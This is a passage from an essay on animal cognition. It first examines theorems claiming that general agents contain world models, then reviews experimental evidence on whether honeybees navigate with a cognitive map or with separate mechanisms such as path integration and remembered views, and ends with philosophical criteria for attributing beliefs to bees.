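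*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't fully observe their environment. In this version δ must be less than one half, because an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as possible, and we would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that a choice between two sequences of sub-goals is enough to recover the probabilities from an agent that never acts at random.

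Cifuentes points out that, strangely, the extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, acting at random is optimal after the first move, and the agent may achieve its goal without ever finding out. This happens because the goals refer to the real states, regardless of what the agent can observe. If the goals referred only to its observations, the agent would not need to know the underlying world.

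Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents can be competent at every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent that responds only to its goal and the current state will exceed any permitted failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that is 99 per cent as likely as a perfect one to complete each step is only about 37 per cent as likely to complete a hundred steps. Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's competence on one transition at a time, such as pressing the handle and having the door open. With *P* = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and *n* = 100, they can guarantee an error of at most about 0.014. But their procedure uses the true probability to decide whether the agent passes, so it can only check whether the agent knows something the tester already knows.

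Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't rule out a list. The environment in the experiment has at most 20 × 5 × 20, or 2,000, possible transitions. With a hundred values of *k* for each, a table of 200,000 entries could give the first move for every choice like the robot's. Another 400 entries could give the agent a way to get from any state to any other. An agent with only these entries would perform perfectly on all these goals, and an experimenter could recover the probabilities from its choices. Yet no entry would contain a probability, and the agent would never calculate one. Like Block's programmers, whoever wrote the table would have needed the knowledge, in this case of the probabilities.

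Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that it uses the model to plan. As the range of goals grows, a list of responses soon becomes impossibly large, so the agent probably stores the information more compactly. Researchers could get more direct evidence by changing one fact about the environment, such as by oiling the door handle, and letting the robot discover the change while it pursues one goal. If the robot stores a single probability for the door, its choices should also change for every other goal that involves opening it. If it stores a list of responses, it would have to correct each entry separately.

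## The tests applied to one case: how honeybees find their way

A honeybee that has found food flies home and dances on the comb. She runs forward while waggling her body, circles back and runs again. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the run lasts longer if the food is further away. Bees that follow this waggle dance in the dark hive can then fly to a place they have never visited.

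Biologists have argued since the 1980s about how much bees know about their surroundings. Some think a bee stores where places lie relative to one another and works out her course from that, while others think she has several separate navigation mechanisms and no map. Experimenters can't tell a bee what to aim for, but they can carry her somewhere unexpected and see which way she flies.

### What the two explanations claim

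Both sides accept that bees use path integration, a running tally of how far they have travelled in each direction. Suppose a bee flies 300 metres east and then 400 metres north to food. The hive is now 300 metres west and 400 metres south, which is 500 metres in a straight line. She can fly that line without having flown it before. But if someone shuts her in a dark box at the food and carries her 200 metres east, her tally doesn't change. She will fly the same 500 metres on the same course and end up 200 metres east of the hive.

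Bees judge distance by how fast the ground seems to move past them, and direction by the sun. Because the sun moves, they correct for the time of day with an internal clock. They also remember views, and can turn or move until what they see matches one of them. Collett, Chittka and Collett (2013) suggest that insects navigate with a collection of such guidance systems, which cooperate and train one another, rather than with a map.

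A bee with a map could work out a route she has never flown. Suppose she also knows that a clump of trees is 100 metres west and 400 metres north of the hive. If an experimenter releases her there, she can subtract the trees' position from the food's position and fly 400 metres east to the food. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats have a "cognitive map" of this kind, as Dhein (2023) recounts.

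*Unpacking the navigation toolbox* describes an intermediate possibility, a "vector map", in which an animal stores several places and the journeys between them but does not represent the whole area in one frame. At the trees, the bee could recall that home is 100 metres east and 400 south, then add the journey from the hive to the food, 300 east and 400 north. The sum is again 400 metres east, so we can't tell from a successful short cut which kind of store she has. Bees may well have the abilities this requires. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees could keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to get home.

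### Gould's displaced bees and the lake

In 1986 the biologist James Gould reported an experiment in which he trained bees to visit a feeder, caught them as they left the hive and released them at another site within their range, out of sight of the feeder. A bee that knew only her outward course should have flown parallel to her usual route, while a bee with a map should have headed for the feeder. Gould reported that most headed for the feeder.

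Other researchers mostly failed to get this result. Rüdiger Wehner and Randolf Menzel concluded in 1990 that displaced bees set off in the direction they would have taken from where they were caught. In 1991 Fred Dyer found that bees took the short cut only if they could see familiar landmarks from the release site. Remembered views could explain both Dyer's result and Gould's. The separate-mechanisms explanation therefore had to include views as well as the tally, and those who believed bees had a map had to explain why bees so often seemed to ignore it.

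Gould had also trained a few bees to visit a boat in the middle of a lake. They danced for it, but hardly any other bees came. Gould suggested that the bees following the dance had worked out that the food was supposed to be on the lake and found this implausible. If the dance were only a flying instruction, they should have gone anyway. In 2008 Margaret Wray and colleagues repeated the test and found that recruits came to a feeder on a lake about as readily as to one on land. This removed the most striking evidence that bees have a map, but it did not refute the idea, because a bee could have a map and not use it to judge dances.

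### Following bees by radar

In these early experiments, an observer could watch a released bee only until she flew out of sight. With harmonic radar, researchers can record a bee's position every three seconds over several hundred metres, using a transponder weighing about ten milligrams glued to her back. Menzel was a sceptic in 1990 but came to favour the map after using the radar.

*Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (Menzel, 2023) reviews the main results. In a 2005 study, displaced bees first flew the course that would have been right if nobody had moved them, then searched in loops. About two-thirds then flew straight to the hive. The others flew to the feeder's location and from there along their usual route home, and few of them stopped to land.

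Path integration predicts the first part of the flight, which is all that earlier observers could have seen, and a map predicts the direct flights afterwards. Both explanations needed changes. A bee that always consulted a map would not begin by flying a long way in the wrong direction, so defenders of the map had to suppose that she uses it only when path integration has failed. Opponents of the map had to explain how a bee could fly straight to the feeder from a place where she had never begun a flight to it.

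Cruse and Wehner (2011) answered with a simulation in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*. Their artificial bee has a path integrator, a set of independent landmark memories, and a separate network that represents its current motivation. When it recognises landmarks, it can combine the home vectors stored with them. The simulation reproduced much of the behaviour that others had attributed to a map, even though the landmark memories had no access to the path integrator's record of position.

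Also in 2011, Menzel and colleagues reported an experiment testing whether bees that had visited one of two possible destinations would fly directly to the other. They trained bees to fly to one feeder, then closed it for two or three days. The bees then followed dances for a second feeder, at the same distance from the hive but in a different direction.

| Distance of each feeder from the hive | Angle between them, seen from the hive | Distance between feeders | Usual next flight |
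|---|---|---|---|
| 650 metres | 30° | 336 metres | To the other feeder |
| 650 metres | 60° | 650 metres | Back to the hive |
| 300 metres | 30° | 155 metres | To the other feeder |
| 300 metres | 60° | 300 metres | To the other feeder |

A bee that could use only one vector at a time would have to go home before trying the other feeder. The crossings therefore count against the simplest version of the separate-mechanisms explanation, but we would expect them equally whether bees have a vector map or a full map. The crossings also show that bees can relate a place they know only from a dance to a place they have visited.

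### Shifting the bees' clock

If home vectors depend on the sun, an experimenter can make them misleading by disturbing a bee's sense of time. In *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) caught bees leaving a feeder and anaesthetised some for six hours, which slows or stops the internal clock. A bee that wakes in the afternoon with its clock still set to morning will misjudge directions from the sun, but any way of getting home that doesn't depend on the sun should still work.

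| Guide for the flight home | Effect of a slow clock |
|---|---|
| Running tally with a sun compass | Wrong direction |
| Home vectors stored with landmarks and tied to the sun | Wrong direction |
| Remembered views | None |
| Map read from the terrain | None |

In the first experiment, on open grassland, the control bees set off on an average heading of 322 degrees and the clock-shifted bees on 24 degrees, 62 degrees further clockwise. After this first leg, the clock-shifted bees found their way home about as well as the controls. Of the 24 clock-shifted bees, 19 returned, compared with 11 of 13 controls. The rest of the flight took the clock-shifted bees 154 seconds on average and the controls 140.

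With so few bees, a moderate effect could have escaped notice. Cheeseman and colleagues calculated that the numbers returning were about 3.5 times as probable if the treatment had no effect as if its effect could have been anywhere from harmless to devastating. But when they compared no effect with a loss of at most 20 per cent, the ratio was only 1.05, which barely favours either. The result is good evidence against the large error that the second row of the table predicts. Dyer accepted in Scientific American that bees probably don't navigate by adding vectors tied to the sun, but he was still not convinced that they have a map.

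The difficulty was with the third row. In *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014) objected that the experiment had tested only one alternative to a map, although insects can also steer by comparing the current scene with remembered ones. They built a computer model of the landscape, blurred it to the resolution of a bee's eye and compared the skylines at two release sites with the one at the feeder. The best match still pointed roughly towards the hive. They also suggested that the anaesthetic had wiped out the home vector instead of shifting it, because the heading expected from a slow clock was also the direction of the feeder.

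Menzel replies that the skyline was too low for a bee to make out and that the clock takes days to recover. The first reply is partly convincing for the open grassland, because Cheung and colleagues modelled the release sites of a second experiment, where a row of bushes was visible. But their model used differences in brightness, so a bee might detect a low line of trees without seeing its shape. She could also use patterns on the ground. The second reply doesn't address whether the drug erased the vector. The experiment therefore refuted one version of the separate-mechanisms explanation but did not rule out another.

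*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* has since shown that a robot can use views to find its way home without a map. The robot first makes a short flight around its base while its path integrator keeps a tally of its movements. It uses the tally to train a small neural network to turn a camera image directly into the direction and distance of home. But the network gives only the way home, so it would not guide a bee that has followed a dance and is looking for somewhere else.

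### Dance followers in the wrong place

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this difference in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*. In their experiment, bees danced to advertise an unscented feeder 384 metres from the hive. The researchers caught bees that had followed these dances as they left the hive, then released them at the hive or at one of five other sites. None of these bees had ever found food at the feeder, so none could have a memory that linked the view there with food.

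If the dance is only a flying instruction, a displaced bee should fly 384 metres in the danced direction and search around the wrong spot, which Wang and colleagues call the virtual feeder. If she also works out where the food lies, her search should shift towards the real feeder. The bees set off on roughly the danced course, but those released beyond the feeder cut it short. At the three sites beyond the feeder, 45, 69 and 94 per cent of bees came closer to the real feeder than to the virtual one, compared with 17 and 28 per cent at the other two sites.

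These percentages are not decisive, because the three sites with the highest figures lay east of the feeder and the hive lay to its west. A bee that drifted homewards as she searched would often have moved towards the feeder too. Wang and colleagues excluded the final straight flight home, but they scored runs within the search only against the real feeder, the virtual feeder and the release site, not the hive.

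More than half the bees from every site made at least one marked run towards the real feeder, which is harder to explain by a pull towards home. Control bees from a distant hive, which could not have known where the feeder was, show roughly how often this happens by chance. None of them made such a run at one release site, but 38 per cent did at another. So the evidence favours some use of the real location, though the raw figures probably overstate the effect. Wang and colleagues explain the bees' indirect flights by errors in recognising landmarks, in the map and in reading the dance. Real navigators make all these errors, but allowing for them makes the theory harder to refute.

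The flying-instruction theory needs at least an addition. One possible addition, which Wang and colleagues consider, is that the dance reminds a bee of landmarks from which she once flew home over a similar distance. They object that this wouldn't explain why the first leg changed differently at each release site. The objection is fair for the first leg, but such reminders could still help to explain the search.

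The later study *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures* (Wang, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether followers expect to see what the dancer saw. The dancers had flown north along a gravel road. All 21 followers released at the hive flew the course the dance indicated before searching, as did 79 per cent of those released beside a similar road and 57 per cent of those released on plain grassland 185 metres away. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but they differed more clearly in where they searched. Bees released by the road searched along it, while those released on the grassland mostly stayed near the release site.

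An expectation drawn from the dance would explain this, but the hive also stood beside a gravel road, so the followers may have found the second road more like home. The best control comes from bees of the same hive that had followed dances for food across grassland. If the expectation theory is right, these bees should not search along a road. When the researchers released them at two roadside sites, the bees at one site did not search along the road, but the searches at the other stretched partly along it. A cleaner test would be to release two groups of bees at the same roadside site, one that had followed dances for food along a road from the hive and one that had followed dances for food in a direction with no road.

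Experiments with tunnels have shown how accurate a bee's path integration is. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, bees had to leave the hive through a tunnel that led them off course. When they came out, both experienced foragers and new recruits immediately turned towards where the feeder should have been, with no landmark to guide them. Path integration alone can therefore let a bee correct her course to a place she has never visited, provided that she makes the detour herself.

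### Simplicity and Morgan's canon

Which explanation Occam's razor favours depends on what one counts. The separate-mechanisms explanation needs fewer kinds of process, since everyone accepts the tally, the compass and the views, and a map would be an addition. But the two explanations may not differ in how much a bee must remember. If she knows ten places, there are 90 possible journeys from one to another (10 × 9), and nobody thinks she stores them all. Under either explanation, she need store only ten vectors to or from the hive. The explanations differ in whether she can freely combine any two of them.

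The case for a map has grown stronger when judged by the number of separate rules each explanation needs. Critics have explained successive results by sun-based vectors, combinations of vectors, and remembered views, whereas one map could guide all these journeys. But defenders of the map have had to add that bees consult it late and often misread it. A fair comparison would fit models of both explanations to some of the radar tracks and test which better predicts the rest.

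Under Morgan's canon, an observer assumes separate mechanisms until something else is needed. Cheung and colleagues apply it when they say that evidence for a map must at least be something no other known mechanism can explain. This standard has been useful because it made researchers test sun-based vectors. But enough separate mechanisms can explain almost anything a bee does, so evidence for a map might never meet the standard. It is also unclear which process is lower. Path integration already involves adding vectors, and so does working out a short cut from two remembered journeys. Fitzpatrick's rule, to favour neither explanation beyond the evidence, seems better here. Under that rule, an observer could accept that bees combine vectors and leave open whether they have a full map.

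### What bees can do with the information

Stich's criterion is how many purposes the information serves. A forager uses the location of food to fly there, to get home and to direct others by dancing. Bees also dance for water, resin and new nest sites. In 2010 James Nieh found that bees that had been attacked at a feeder butted their heads against dancers advertising it, which tends to stop the dance. They may have recognised the dancers by smell, so this is weaker evidence that the location itself served a new purpose. Location information serves more purposes than a stored rule of grammar does, but nearly all of them concern travel.

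Bees do better on new combinations. To cross between feeders, a bee had to combine a location she knew from her own flights with one she had learned from a dance. If Wang and colleagues are right about displaced recruits, a bee can also infer which way to fly from the food's location and her own. But in Cruse and Wehner's simulation, the record of position is inferentially isolated, so their model shows how a navigator could behave flexibly even if its states didn't meet Stich's standard.

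Pylyshyn's criterion gives a mixed result. A bee can learn a location from her own flight or from a dance, and she flies there in either case, much as people respond alike to a spoken warning and a written one. In the experiment with two feeders, bees that had followed more than 15 rounds of the dance usually went first to the location it indicated, while the others usually tried their old feeder. The extra rounds may have given them better information, or may just have stimulated them more strongly. The lake experiment would have been a clearer case if its result had held up. The evidence against explaining the behaviour by knowledge is that displaced bees fly their old course even over familiar ground, where they should be able to recognise that it is wrong. They don't always make this mistake, since the row of bushes in Cheeseman and colleagues' second experiment seemed to prevent it.

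The evidence is weakest for goals. A bee leaving the hive heads for food and a bee leaving a feeder heads home, so how she uses a route depends on her state. *Navigation outside of the box* adds that her readiness to take a short cut varies with how demanding it is. But some displaced bees flew home through the feeder's location, which Menzel attributes to a change of motivation during the flight. Without independent evidence of what the bee wanted, that explanation would fit any route.

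Bees can also respond to the value of an outcome without representing it. When a hive overheats, the bees inside unload water collectors faster, and the collectors fetch more water. A collector needs only to notice how long she waits to be unloaded. None of the radar experiments described here devalued the food. Researchers could train bees to two feeders with different scents, make one scent unpleasant inside the hive, and release the bees far from both feeders. A bee that works out her course from a location and its current value should avoid the feeder with that scent on her first flight. Like Dickinson's rats, though, she might have to taste the food again first.

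### Whether bees have beliefs

Knowing whether bees have a map would not settle whether they have beliefs. A map used only to steer flight could be part of a special-purpose mechanism, while even a single remembered vector could behave like a belief if it combined freely with other information and with different goals.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that bees have beliefs and desires. They learn, evidence changes the states that guide them, and the same information about nectar can lead to a flight or a dance depending on what the bee is trying to do. Carruthers accepts that bees can't combine every idea with every other, but thinks it is enough that they meet a modest version of Evans's generality constraint. He cited Gould's lake among his evidence. Without that evidence, the claim that bees evaluate what they learn from dances is weaker, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend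 on it.

Michael Tetzlaff and Georges Rey also start from the way bees recombine directions and distances. If bees can distinguish 36 directions and 20 distances, these combine into 720 vectors, and a recruit can follow one she has never met before. As in Evans's language of a hundred sentences, the best explanation is that separate states for direction and distance help to cause each flight. Tetzlaff and Rey conclude that the bee's representations are real inner causes and not just a convenient way for observers to describe her. This is strong evidence against a stored list of responses, one for each vector, but weaker evidence for belief, since a speaker's stored grammar may be just as systematic without consisting of beliefs.

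Elisabeth Camp accepts that bees can recombine what they represent, but she thinks conceptual thought also requires using representations when nothing in the surroundings prompts them, for instance to work out how to reach a distant goal. She objects that bees seem to use what they know mainly when a dance, a landmark or a present need prompts them to. Her objection doesn't depend on whether bees think in sentences, since she argues elsewhere that a creature can reason with maps.

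An observation from the 1950s makes this less clear-cut. Martin Lindauer found that some foragers danced at night for places they had visited by day, adjusting the angle of the dance to the sun's position below the horizon. These bees were using a stored location hours before any bee could fly there, though it is hard to say what goal the dance could have served.
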